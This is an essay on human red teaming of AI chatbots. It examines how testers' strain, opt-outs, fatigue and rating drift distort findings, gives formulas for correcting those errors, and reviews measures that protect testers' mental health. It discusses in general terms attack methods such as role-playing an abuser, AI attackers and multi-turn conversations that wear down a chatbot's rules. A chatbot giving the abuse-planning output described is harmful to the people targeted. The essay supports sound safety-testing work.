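Spending a morning role-playing an abusive husband is only worthwhile if Dana's report describes the chatbot accurately. Strain could make the report less accurate by changing which attacks testers try or how harmful they think the results are. The table lists seven ways this might happen. Researchers have seen parts of some of them in red teams, but nobody seems to have traced one from a strained tester to a wrong finding.

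| Route | Likely error | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the worst topics | Missed flaws | Mostly inferred; some red teamers choose their own topics, but not for recorded reasons |
| Opting out | Missed flaws, especially if the best testers refuse | A few raters in one red-teaming project skipped conversations; effect on results not measured |
| Fatigue and stopping early | Missed flaws and careless ratings | One red teamer stopped early; otherwise inferred from annotators |
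| Desensitisation | Harm ratings too low | Inferred from the general public and content workers |
| Heightened alertness | Harm ratings too high | Inferred from content workers |
| Resignation of the most affected | Ratings from unusually tolerant people | Inferred from people who checked pornographic images |
| Sympathy for the model | Gentler attacks | Inferred from virtual-reality experiments |

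### Topics that go untested

Testers who choose their own topics can avoid the ones they find most distressing without telling anybody. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose their own, so their attacks reflect what they were willing to write about as well as how the models behaved. Since a small minority made most of the attacks, a few people avoiding the same topic could have left a large gap in what was tested.

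*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, used software to sort samples of attacks from several exercises into twenty groups by subject. Sexual and other explicit creative writing made up about 16% of Anthropic's sample but only 2% of the sample from the DEFCON hacker convention. Clearly, some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did not avoid sexual material. The DEFCON volunteers may have felt shy about it in public, or been more interested in passwords, which came up often. No group was labelled as suicide or child abuse, but a rare topic would not form its own group.

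Red teams can also miss a topic because nobody thought of it. Gillespie and colleagues point out that social media companies first relied on their own engineers to spot harmful content, and that the engineers found some harms obvious but didn't recognise others. A list of completed attacks looks the same whether testers couldn't face a topic or never considered it.

Some testers may tackle a difficult topic but hold back. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind's paper on a chatbot called Sparrow, hints at one reason. It reports that, in response to workers' comments, the researchers changed the instructions to say they understood that conversations might not reflect workers' real beliefs. A tester who worries about being taken for a racist may well write a milder attack than a real racist would. Testers who use ready-made prompts to feel less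 responsible could also miss flaws, because they will find only those the prompts can expose.

In the same project, two people who rated conversations said they had skipped one about sexual content because it made them uncomfortable. Raters read each conversation before deciding whether to do the task, so skipping it did not spare them from reading it. It also removed the kind of conversation a safety team most needs to know about. If raters skip the most upsetting outputs, the remaining ratings will make a chatbot look safer than it is. Only two people reported doing this, though, and the researchers collected 533 completed surveys.

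In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), annotators could skip a news article and its comments for personal reasons, but none did. They may have found the comments bearable, or they may have felt awkward about refusing. If they felt awkward, the data would have no gaps but might contain some careless labels.

Opt-outs weaken red teaming most when the people who refuse a topic would have tested it best. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, participants who were more sensitive to bias tended to make more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.49).

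### Attacks that end too soon

Most of the Korean participants had stalled conversations and failed prompts at first, then improved quickly after their first success. A tester who stops ten minutes early, as one of them did, may lose the most productive part of the session. Weidinger and colleagues' testers averaged about 16 turns per conversation, and the chatbot sometimes followed the rules at first but broke them later. A tester too tired to continue past the fourth turn would miss those later failures.

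*Annotator in the Loop* (2024) reports that toxic content distressed annotators and reduced the time they were willing to work. Mixing in positive material helped somewhat. The annotators were rating text, not attacking a chatbot, but red teamers probably cut some sessions short for the same reason.

Sympathy could also lead testers to end an attack early. It may have led some participants to stop giving shocks in the virtual Milgram experiment that Pendse and colleagues cite. But nobody in the group that interacted by text stopped, so the experiment is weak evidence about testers who type to a chatbot.

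Something similar to sympathy affected ratings in the DeepMind study. When a chatbot behaved well at first and produced harmful content later, some annotators blamed the attacker for forcing or tricking it. This may reflect a considered view about responsibility rather than sympathy for the chatbot, but it affects the findings in the same way, because the annotators excuse an output that could still hurt someone.

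Resignations can change a team's ratings even if no individual's judgement changes. At the Chinese e-commerce company where some men left the team that checked pornographic images, the people who stayed may have been more tolerant of such images, which would have lowered the team's average harm rating. The average could instead have risen if the men who left were exhausted and had been approving images with little scrutiny.

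### When ratings drift

Desensitisation could lower harm ratings over time. Zhang and colleagues interviewed a content worker who said that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud" judgement.

Experiments with the general public support this, but the effect is small. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 people, which found that they judged a misdeed less severely after reading the same description of it repeatedly. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron) then tested whether the effect lasts outside a short experiment. Over 15 days, the researchers texted 607 Americans headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. The next day, participants rated how unethical each act was from 0 to 100, averaging 79.4 for headlines they had seen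 before and 80.9 for new ones.

A drop of about one and a half points will not make anyone overlook a plan for stalking someone. Participants also saw the same headlines repeatedly, whereas a tester sees hundreds of different outputs on the same theme, and it is unclear whether getting used to one makes people more lenient about the next. But testers see such outputs for months, and more repetition generally made participants more lenient.

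Small changes matter most for borderline outputs, which can be common. The Korean participants classed 14 of their 82 attacks as ambiguous, and counting those as successes would raise the success rate from 63% to 80%.

Heightened alertness should have the opposite effect, since someone who sees threats everywhere is likely to see them in harmless replies. One of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed felt both hardened and hypersensitive. A team with both problems could have a steady average harm rating while its individual ratings became less accurate.

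Studies that follow the same raters over time are more useful, but the available ones use milder material. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Any two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first of seven batches and 68% in the last. Adjusted for chance, their agreement score fell from 92 to 60. Two of them also gave longer and longer runs of identical labels, as if labelling automatically.

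Fatigue may not be the main reason agreement fell. The students agreed almost perfectly on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and much less on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. They were supposed to work independently, but when they labelled the same tweet in the same minute, they may have been sitting together and talking. Agreement may have fallen partly because they stopped doing this as their university deadlines approached. Lower agreement also means that the labels became less reliable, but not necessarily more lenient.

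Ratings can drift upwards too. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled text from research papers and noted, among other things, whether it was annoying. One annotator marked 5.6% of items from recent papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so gradual irritation doesn't explain the jump well. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the annotators labelled the second, and knowing the early results may have changed what this annotator noticed.

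Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data and found that the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13.2 points out of 100, about nine times the effect of repetition in the headline experiment. They argue that many people have no settled opinion on such questions and make one up when asked. Their result is therefore good evidence that bad ratings can change a conclusion, but not that strain produces bad ratings.

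### Who the raters are and what they are told

A rater's identity can affect harm ratings, an effect that could be mistaken for strain. Weidinger and colleagues had 225 testers follow computer-generated instructions to attack a chatbot in 8,360 conversations. Some instructions asked for hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race, gender or both. Annotators from the targeted group thought the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule in 45% of cases.

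The paper gives two figures for annotators outside the group, 30% in the text and 39% in a table. The table also lists their rates for hate speech and stereotypes as 41% each, so the combined rate should be about 41%. The real gap between the two sets of annotators is therefore probably closer to 4 points than to 15. It was clear only for hate speech, where annotators from the targeted group reported a violation in 50% of cases. Only 17% of the conversations were rated by both sets.

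People in the targeted group were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. A manager who attributes a group member's high ratings to oversensitivity might be disregarding expertise. If a group member opts out and an outsider takes over, hate-speech ratings might fall even though nobody has become desensitised.

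Instructions can also change the results. Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions and tried them on five models, and another AI judged whether each attempt succeeded. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

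| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad harm / narrower harm / very specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The kind of harm affected the success rate almost as much as the model under attack did. Starting from a rate of 17%, a typical change in the kind of harm would raise it to about 20%, and a typical change of model would raise it to about 21%.

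An AI attacker doesn't get tired or upset, so strain can't explain any of these differences. Human testers might react differently to the same wording. The results for examples and definitions are less certain than the others because the five original sets of instructions differed in more than whether they included them.

Still, a company could easily mistake an effect of the instructions' wording for an effect of strain. Suppose it adds definitions of harm to the instructions in the third week of an exercise, and the success rate drops from 19% to 15%. The manager might blame exhaustion among the testers when the new wording caused the drop.

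### An invented example

Suppose a red team plans 200 attempts to get a chatbot to help abusers. Testers who have lived with a controlling partner will make 60 of the attempts and succeed in 20% of them, or 12. Other testers will make the remaining 140 and succeed in 5%, or 7. The overall success rate would be 19 out of 200, or 9.5%.

If the experienced testers opt out, the team has 7 successes in 140 attempts, or 5%. If tired raters then recognise only 70% of the harmful outputs, they will count about five of the seven, and the company will report a failure rate of 3.5%. This is nearly two-thirds lower than the original rate, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

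If the other testers took over the 60 abandoned attempts, they would probably add three successes, for a total of 10 out of 200. The rate would stay at 5% rather than return to the original figure.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the experienced testers opt out and the raters are jumpy instead of tired. They catch all seven harmful outputs but also flag 5% of the 133 harmless ones. The company would then report a rate of about 9.8%, close to the correct figure, but about half of the outputs it counted as harmful would be harmless.

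These numbers are made up, and the real gap between the two groups of testers could be much smaller. Weidinger and colleagues found that people who tried to elicit stereotypes about their own group were not significantly more successful than outsiders. If experience makes no difference, losing the experienced testers would not change the success rate, though some topics might still go untested.

### Whether a red team needs an accurate rate

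Red teamers might object that their job is to find examples, not to estimate rates. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a similar working definition of red teaming as structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities. Once Dana has gotten one plan from the chatbot for cutting a woman off from her friends, engineers can start working on the flaw, whether the chatbot gives such plans 3.5% or 9.5% of the time.

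This is a good reason not to treat a red team's success rate as a measure of how dangerous a chatbot is. But the gaps also matter to someone who only wants examples. In the invented exercise, the testers who opted out would have produced 12 of the 19 successes, perhaps including some that nobody else would have thought of. The tired raters would then have discarded about two of the remaining seven. Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise cannot rule out harms it didn't test for, yet a manager who sees no findings about partner abuse may well assume that the chatbot handles it safely.

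Companies also use red-team results to compare models. If a team tests the old model in its first week and the new one in its fourth, when the testers are exhausted, the new model may look safer than it is. Ganguli and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning Anthropic's crowdworkers to models at random without telling them which model they had.

Biased judgements can also affect the chatbot itself. Anthropic used its crowdworkers' choices between pairs of replies to train a model that scored other outputs for harm, then used those scores to make its chatbots safer. Choosing the worse of two replies is probably less vulnerable to desensitisation than scoring each one, since someone who finds both mild may still see which is worse, but it doesn't prevent errors from tired workers who click at random.

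### How to detect and correct the errors

A company should record each opt-out as a missing result rather than drop it from the total. In the invented exercise, it would report seven successes in 140 attempts, with another 60 planned but not made. The full 200 attempts could have produced anywhere from 7 to 67 successes. That range is too wide to be much use, but it shows how little the team knows. If the experienced testers had succeeded 20% of the time on similar topics before, the manager could estimate 12 missing successes, which would bring the success rate back to 9.5%. This assumes they would have done equally well on a topic they could not face.

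The record of an opt-out needs to include the topic and the number of attempts, but not the tester's reasons. If testers expect an opt-out to count against them, they may make weak attempts instead of refusing, and those failed attempts will look like evidence that the chatbot is safe.

When a red teamer abandons a topic, it should go to someone else who is willing and has relevant experience. If there is no such person, software could generate variations of attacks that have already worked. Giving every abandoned topic to the one colleague who never refuses would fill the gaps, but the team would then miss whatever that colleague overlooks in those topics.

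To check for drift in ratings, a manager can insert calibration items, which are outputs whose harmfulness other people have already agreed on. Suppose raters recognise 70% of the harmful ones and never flag a harmless one. The manager can then divide the reported 3.5% by 0.7 to get 5%. If raters also raise false alarms, the correction is:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

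For the jumpy raters, this gives (9.75 − 5) ÷ (100 − 5), which is again 5%. Neither correction accounts for the testers who opted out.

Calibration takes more items than a manager might expect. If raters catch 14 out of 20 harmful items, their real detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. But each item is more disturbing text for someone to read, so it makes sense to spread the items across the whole team.

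Some researchers show people the same item twice to see whether they give the same answer. The two annotators who labelled annoying text kept their original label for 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats, so people can change their minds about a fifth of the time even when the content isn't disturbing. A red team needs to know its own normal rate before blaming strain for inconsistent ratings. Repeats can also make harm ratings too lenient, because people judge a misdeed less harshly when they have read about it before. New items of similar severity would avoid this.

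Second raters should be people who neither wrote the attack nor spent the day reading similar ones. Anthropic's crowdworkers rated the success of their own attacks, and a tester who is proud or ashamed of an attack may not judge it well. Agreement between two equally tired raters is weak evidence, since both may miss the same things. Weidinger and colleagues had two annotators explain their ratings and brought in a third when the ratings differed by at least two steps on a four-point scale. A red team could do this for a random sample of outputs, including some that the first rater called harmless, because checking only those rated harmful would not reveal flaws the first rater missed.

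Comparing early and late sessions can reveal changes that an overall figure hides. The Setswana students' overall agreement, for example, counted as "excellent" despite the steep decline. The comparison is fair only if topics come up in random order, since a team that saves the worst topics for last will get different results at the end even if nobody is tired. Attack success is harder to interpret than ratings because testers also improve with practice, so a steady success rate could mean that growing skill is offsetting growing fatigue.

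A team could also ask testers how they feel during the work and compare their answers with their ratings from the same hour. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), annotators rating toxic text answered well-being questions about every two and three-quarter hours. At their worst moment, 62% of them said the task affected them more negatively than similar work without toxic language. In DeepMind's later Sparrow project, only 12 of the 533 completed surveys (2.3%) reported a worse effect than similar tasks. Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts people and the second counts surveys. Someone who felt bad in one survey out of ten would count fully towards the 62%, but only one of their ten surveys would count towards the 2.3%. A red team that wants to link strain to ratings should therefore keep every answer and record when it was given. It should also keep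 the answers from the managers who assign the work, because testers may otherwise say they feel fine.

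## How a red-teaming programme can protect its staff

Nobody seems to have tested any protective measure on red teamers in a trial, so their employers have to rely on trials with other people, the practices of other professions and common sense. Some popular measures have failed in trials, and nobody has run trials of some of the sensible ones.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-known protection for content moderators is software that turns disturbing pictures grey or blurs them. In 2019 Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishan tried both at Google with moderators doing their normal work. Greyscale made the work easier to bear, but the moderators struggled with fully blurred pictures. A year later Anubrata Das and colleagues let crowdworkers unblur only the parts they needed to see, which reduced the emotional effect without making them slower or less accurate.

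Both tools should help people who test image generators, but they offer little to someone like Dana, the invented tester who plays a controlling husband. Most text is already black and white, and she can't judge a sentence while it is blurred. A rough equivalent for text would be a one-line summary that Dana reads before deciding whether to open the full reply.

Workers may also not use the tools they have. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, about a third of respondents could turn off video while they worked but never did. People who worked longer without a break tended to find blurring and face-blocking more useful (correlations of 0.34 and 0.48).

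Two trials suggest that playing Tetris can reduce intrusive memories. The theory is that moving shapes around uses the same mental capacity as picturing a scene, which makes the picture less likely to come back. In a 2018 trial with 71 people who had just been in road accidents, those who recalled the accident and then played Tetris had 62% fewer intrusive memories over the next week than a comparison group. Marie Kanstrup and colleagues (2024) tested a similar session on 144 healthcare workers with intrusive memories of their work during the pandemic. Five weeks later, the treated group had a median of one such memory a week and the comparison group had five.

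That is a large effect in people whose trauma came from their jobs. But the sessions were guided, and participants briefly recalled the memory before playing, which is different from just opening the game after a bad morning. The method targets mental images, so it might have helped Selinger and Leong with the dead face they couldn't forget, but there is no obvious reason it would help a tester who feels ashamed of having been a convincing bully.

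Resilience training is meant to strengthen people before anything goes wrong. Pendse and colleagues recommend building it into the working day, following a programme designed to keep moderators detached at work without dulling their feelings at home. The evidence for such training in general is weak. A 2020 Cochrane review of 44 trials, mostly with healthcare staff, found somewhat lower stress and depression afterwards but no clear effect on anxiety, and the reviewers had very little confidence in any of these results. Companies that offer the training should not use it to justify longer hours.

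Trauma-focused therapy has much stronger support, but it is a treatment for people who are already ill. A 2013 Cochrane review covered 70 trials with 4,761 people and found that therapies in which patients work through the memory of a trauma reduced PTSD symptoms. A red teamer with PTSD should get this treatment. A red teamer troubled by guilt may need something else, such as therapy for moral injury, but those therapies are newer and have mostly been used with veterans.

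Single-session debriefing is the measure to avoid. In the form researchers tested, a counsellor sees people within days of a traumatic event and talks them through what happened and how they felt. A 2002 Cochrane review of 15 trials found that it did not prevent PTSD. In one trial with burns patients, 26% of those who were debriefed had PTSD 13 months later, compared with 9% of those who were not. The debriefed patients had worse burns to begin with, so the session may not have caused the whole difference, but nothing in the other trials suggests that it helps. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against using it to prevent or treat PTSD. A well-meaning manager who makes a red teamer retell the day's worst conversation to a counsellor may do harm.

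### Getting out of the part

Actors also use the term "debriefing", but for a milder practice in which the cast discusses how it felt to play their characters. Nobody has to relive a trauma, and the aim is for actors to hear that their reactions are normal. De-roling is a deliberate routine for leaving a role and returning to one's own identity. Pendse and colleagues recommend both, and suggest that remote workers use separate chat programs or computer profiles in place of a separate room. They also borrow a technique from journalists who handle violent footage, some of whom imagine putting on a raincoat before they look at it.

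Adapted to Dana's job, a routine might go like this:

1. Before starting, Dana opens a computer profile used only for red teaming and gives the husband a name.
2. Dana sets a stopping point, such as 45 minutes.
3. At that point Dana closes the conversation and logs out, even if the attack is about to work.
4. Dana gets up, leaves the room and changes something physical, perhaps by taking off a jacket worn only for this work.
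5. Dana says or writes a few differences between the two of them. The husband thinks he is entitled to his wife's password, and Dana doesn't.
6. Dana logs in to an ordinary profile to rate the output and write the report.
7. A colleague asks how it went. Dana can talk about the husband, or about lunch.

Red teamers should leave the role before they start rating. Teenage girls who played patients for medical students also asked to come out of character before giving feedback.

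Almost nobody has tested whether these measures work. Pendse and colleagues rely on theatre practitioners, whose advice rests on experience rather than trials. Their suggestion that red teamers picture the malicious user as a separate person working alongside them might backfire. In the Canadian police exercises, colleagues saw the false identity reappear more often in officers who had used imagination exercises to picture their undercover selves. Until somebody tests the suggestion, a plain routine seems safer than one that involves vividly imagining a character.

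A red team could easily test this routine by flipping a coin each day to decide whether testers follow it or take an ordinary break of the same length. The next morning, the team would ask them how they slept and whether the character they played had come to mind. If testers do just as well after an ordinary break, the company can drop the routine.

### What the companies say they do

OpenAI acknowledges in its 2024 paper on external red teaming that the work can cause psychological harm. Pendse and colleagues quote the paper's remedies as "mental health resources, fair compensation, and informed consent". When OpenAI invited outside experts to join its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it promised to pay them for projects but warned that their work might stay confidential indefinitely.

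Anthropic described its arrangements most specifically in 2022, when it let crowdworkers choose their topics and let reviewers preview and skip conversations. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic says it hires crowdworkers only through platforms that pay fairly and follow its wellness standards, which it sets out in its contract with suppliers.

Gillespie and colleagues note that Microsoft has told customers that red teaming is "mentally taxing". In a 2025 paper on lessons from testing 100 products, Microsoft's red team wrote that testers need mental health support and a way to disengage.

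The Google DeepMind researchers who built Sparrow let people skip conversations and surveyed their well-being. The founder of Google's Content Adversarial Red Team has since written a beginner's guide for Indicator, a publication about digital deception. The guide opens with sensible warnings about breaking the law, and its six steps include building personas and a library of prompts, but none of them covers looking after the tester.

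Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama 2 model reports that more than 350 people took part in red teaming, including contractors and outside vendors. It describes their expertise but not how the company looked after them. Meta says its content moderation contracts require counselling and healthcare, so it could easily include the same clause in contracts for red teaming.

All of this is what companies say about themselves, and most of it is principles. An applicant can't tell from "informed consent" how many hours of abuse the job involves, or from "a way to disengage" whether they would lose pay by stopping. Gillespie and colleagues point out that volunteers and crowdworkers get only what the organisers choose to provide.

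Research on crowdwork suggests that warnings and protections for workers who quit are often inadequate. *Locating Risk* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, draws on interviews with 23 people who design tasks such as labelling violent content or simulating harmful behaviour. They had no shared standard for warnings, and platforms did little to enforce existing rules. Some designers feared that a frank warning would scare workers off or bias the data. Workers who quit early could lose their pay.

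In a follow-up study, *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) asked 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform employees to help design better warnings. Few of the workers could remember a platform asking whether they were willing to see sensitive material. One worker, who was shown a sign-up form that included the question but did not guarantee protection, said that answering "no" should stop such tasks from appearing. A platform employee said the form "gives the company or the employer some cover".

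*Who Sees the Dark for AI?* proposes that developers report on labour as they already report on models. They would state who reviewed dangerous material, for how long, whether those people could refuse, and what care they had after the contract ended. The essay is unsigned and so carries little authority, but the idea is good. The report would take up a page per model and give outsiders a firmer basis for comparing companies than their stated principles.

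### What the law requires

British employers must protect their employees' physical and mental health as far as is reasonably practicable. But an employee who sues over stress at work usually has to show that the employer could have foreseen that this particular person would become ill. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the Court of Appeal also said that an employer with a confidential counselling service was unlikely to be in breach of its duty. This gave companies a legal reason to buy counselling even if it didn't help their staff. In 2007, the same court upheld damages for an overworked Intel employee even though the company had a counselling service, because counselling could not have reduced her workload.

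An Australian case is closer to red teaming. Zagi Kozarov was a solicitor in a unit that prosecuted sexual offences, many of them against children, and developed PTSD. Her employer had a policy on this risk but did not put it into practice. In 2022 Australia's High Court restored her award of A$435,000. Several judges thought the work was so obviously dangerous to mental health that the employer should have acted before she showed signs of illness. The court also accepted that she would have agreed to move to other work if offered it.

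Kozarov's cases involved real children, so a red team's lawyers could argue that invented abuse is less dangerous. They would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen any harm, since leading AI companies have published papers that mention the risk. Most Australian states count contractors and volunteers as workers for safety purposes, but a crowdworker in one country who tests a model for a company in another may find it hard to enforce any of these duties.

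### Before the first session

A programme can be sensible even if trials have not tested most of its measures, as long as the company knows which ones are untested. The table lists eleven measures in the order a new tester would encounter them.

| Measure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Honest disclosure before hiring | Warnings tested on the public, where they did not reduce distress; the case for informed choice is reasoned |
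| Voluntary screening | Reasoned; a related check on soldiers did not help |
| Limits on continuous hours | Short breaks tested in other jobs; the limit itself is reasoned |
| Prepared prompts | Reasoned, from one interview and old experiments on persuasion |
| Pairs instead of lone work | Borrowed from undercover policing |
| Rotation | Borrowed from social work |
| Opt-outs without penalty | Borrowed from research ethics |
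| Confidential peer support | Borrowed from content moderation; a naval version was tested, with no clear benefit |
| Independent clinicians | Treatment for PTSD tested; independence reasoned |
| Follow-up after leaving | Reasoned, from undercover policing |
| Equal terms for contractors | Reasoned |

Employers should tell applicants what the work involves before they sign a contract, when they can still easily turn the job down. One worker in Zhang and colleagues' workshops called their team's job advertisement "absurdly vague". A better advertisement for Dana's job would say that testers play abusers and victims, how many hours a week this takes, what the worst material is like and what happens to people who refuse a topic.

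Disclosing what the work involves lets people choose whether to do it, but the warning itself is unlikely to make the material easier to bear. In 2023 Victoria Bridgland and colleagues combined 12 studies of trigger warnings and found that they did not reduce distress and made people slightly more anxious beforehand. If a frank description puts off half the applicants, the company has learned something about the job, and it would probably have lost many of those people later anyway.

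Screening should match people to topics. A red teamer in Zhang and colleagues' study suggested asking new workers what they are comfortable with and offering other assignments where necessary. Applicants who think their answers will decide whether they get the job have a strong reason to lie, so the answers should go to a clinician who tells the programme only which topics each person should avoid.

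Employers should ask red teamers again every few weeks what upsets them. A task designer told Qian and colleagues that a week of such work was enough for people to learn this, but later in the same session worried that the work could be numbing. In the Korean study, people's advance ratings of discomfort did not predict some of the bad reactions.

### During the work

Reasonable evidence from other jobs suggests that short breaks help. In a 2022 review of experiments, breaks of up to ten minutes left people somewhat less tired and more energetic. A 90-minute limit on continuous work is a defensible starting point, because the nine red teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey worked for about that long at a stretch and people with longer stretches slept worse. The limit is still a guess, and a team whose testers are worn out after an hour should lower it.

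Prepared prompts spare testers from inventing abuse, which may reduce both guilt and self-persuasion. Many teams already keep a library of prompts to save time. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026), a workshop proposal, suggests libraries of scenarios and role prompts to support human testers. Someone still has to write the first version, but many sessions can then reuse it. Old prompts miss new flaws, so a team might still have volunteers invent prompts in a few sessions a month.

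The value of working in pairs is harder to judge. Judging by the Honolulu officers' answers, a partner may relieve loneliness but little else, and pairing exposes a second person to the material. It seems worthwhile if the two divide the job, with one playing the husband while the other takes notes, watches the clock and rates the output, and then swap.

Rotation doesn't reduce the total amount of abuse that a team handles. If a project needs 60 hours of role-play a week, four testers could do 15 hours each, or twelve could do five. If every hour does the same harm, rotation shares the harm more fairly but doesn't reduce it. If harm starts only after about ten hours a week, rotation prevents nearly all of it. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Pendse and colleagues recommend varied assignments for a different reason: researchers on social work advise giving each person a mix of cases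 so that the job doesn't become rote. Either way, the other assignments must be a real change from abusive role-play, which rules out moving a tester from the role of an abusive husband to that of an abusive father.

Testers can opt out freely only if they aren't penalised for it. Crowdworkers on a fixed fee who stop three-quarters of the way through may get nothing for the time they have already worked, so many will carry on. Task designers have reason to worry about losing people, but they can calculate the added expense. If one person in ten stops early, getting 100 completed sessions means recruiting about 111 people, and paying all of them in full adds 11% to the wage bill. The company also needs to have other work ready for employees who refuse a topic, so that they don't look idle.

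Some platforms let workers filter out tasks in advance. Qian and colleagues found that several workers preferred to decide task by task, because a filter would leave them with less work, while others wanted to block particular categories. One task designer expected that so many people would use the filter that studies would run short of participants. If that is right, it suggests that many of the people now doing these tasks would rather not. Filters by topic would let a worker avoid sexual violence without also losing tasks that only contain swearing, but a platform employee said that building them would require large, accurately labelled sets of tasks.

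### Support during and after the job

Zhang and colleagues make eight recommendations, which they call the AURA framework. They say employers should tell recruits about the work's psychological effects, keep training them, let people adjust their tools, act on their complaints about those tools, offer flexible support, help colleagues get to know one another, show people what their work has achieved, and give them a career path. The workers in their workshops broadly approved, but no organisation has tried the framework.

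One worker in the workshops said they would be less likely to attend a career event, even a useful one, because it would cut into the production hours on which the company measured them. Likewise, if de-roling, breaks and counselling don't count as working time, the people under most pressure will skip them.

Peer support may be the most useful measure for testers who can't talk about the job at home. Moderators who could talk to colleagues were less distressed, but trials of peer support are less encouraging. The Royal Navy trained sailors to check on shipmates after traumatic events, and in a trial on 12 warships this made no clear difference to mental health, though it did no harm. Pendse and colleagues suggest paying current and former testers to act as peer advocates, who would at least know the work.

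Confidentiality agreements may not cover testers' feelings about their work, but a contractor who could be sued needs to know for certain. The agreement should therefore state that only the prompts and the flaws testers find are secret. Testers from different companies could then meet and talk about the work.

Clinicians need to be independent of the employer as well as available. Pendse and colleagues report that many moderators avoided counsellors because they feared that their employer would find out, or that they would traumatise the counsellor. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees called workplace therapy a waste because the rules forbade discussing non-work problems. A better arrangement is for the company to pay an outside practice with experience of this kind of work, receive bills without names, and let staff discuss anything.

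Follow-up matters because some reactions, guilt in particular, may take months to appear. An automated questionnaire probably isn't enough. In a trial with about 10,000 British soldiers returning from Afghanistan, some platoons answered questions about their mental health and got advice tailored to their answers, while others got general advice. More than a year later, the first group was no healthier and no more likely to have sought help. A phone call from a clinician who can book an appointment might do better. Calls at three and six months would be a reasonable start, and people who left early should get them too.

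Contractors need the same protections, but paying for their treatment after the project ends is usually difficult. Pendse and colleagues point to the American actors' union, whose members get health insurance if they earn about $27,540 a year or work more than 106 days. A tester who worked 15 hours a week at $20 an hour for a year would earn $15,600, too little to qualify by earnings, but could qualify by days worked if those hours were spread over three days a week. Somebody who tests for one weekend would not qualify either way. For short contracts, it would be simpler for the company to pay the outside practice in advance for a fixed number of sessions, which the tester could use within the following year.

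### Unused counsellors and watchful managers

Organisers of red-teaming events have argued that the events were safe, since nobody used the on-call therapists. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may have needed help but not asked for it, because of stigma or because they didn't know it was available. A reaction can also start the next day, after the therapist has left. Testers at a company may not seek help because they fear for their jobs or have no time. The fact that nobody saw a therapist doesn't prove that people are suffering either, since most people at a public event typed for a short time and probably went home happy.

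A programme can ask its testers how they are coping, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring well-being can turn into workplace surveillance, and that it increases a company's legal risk if the results are bad. A manager who sees that a tester's mood has dropped for three weeks might offer help, or might not renew the contract. Testers who suspect they could lose their contracts will report that they feel fine, and the data will then be worthless as well as intrusive.

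Removing names does not make answers anonymous in a team of five, because everyone will know who the unhappy person is. The outside practice should therefore hold the answers and report only on groups of, say, ten or more, combining several teams or months if necessary. It should not collect anything testers haven't chosen to give, such as typing speed or webcam footage. For day-to-day use, testers can keep their own records. Pendse and colleagues describe a method from war photography in which people learn how stress usually shows in their behaviour, emotions, outlook and body, then watch for those signs themselves. A tester who knows that their stress usually starts to show in missed deadlines and extra drinks can notice it without telling a manager.

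A company is unlikely to reduce its legal risk by avoiding looking for harm. The Kozarov case suggests that not having noticed any symptoms is a weak defence when the work is obviously dangerous.

### Letting software do it

The simplest protection is to automate the role-play so that nobody has to play the manipulator. A program can write and send the messages, and try repeatedly, without exposing staff to the shame or fatigue they might feel in the role. If the harm comes mainly from enacting the role, automation removes most of it.

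But someone usually has to read what the program finds. In the simulation by Feffer and colleagues, an AI judge counted roughly 3,500 successful attacks. At a minute each, people would need nearly 60 hours to check all of those harmful replies. Dana produced one in a whole morning of acting. Automation can therefore turn a job that includes some disturbing material into one that consists almost entirely of it.

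Partial automation has a similar effect. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tested a shopping chatbot with and without AI help. The AI suggested messages, flagged possible failures and drafted reports, while the researchers deliberately left humans to read the chatbot's replies and decide what to do next. With help, the average share of attempts that drew a bad reply rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. A bad reply from a shopping assistant is often an invented product detail, which is unlikely to distress the tester. The same improvement on a chatbot that advises abusers would produce more than three times as many plans like the one Dana got, for the same number of attempts.

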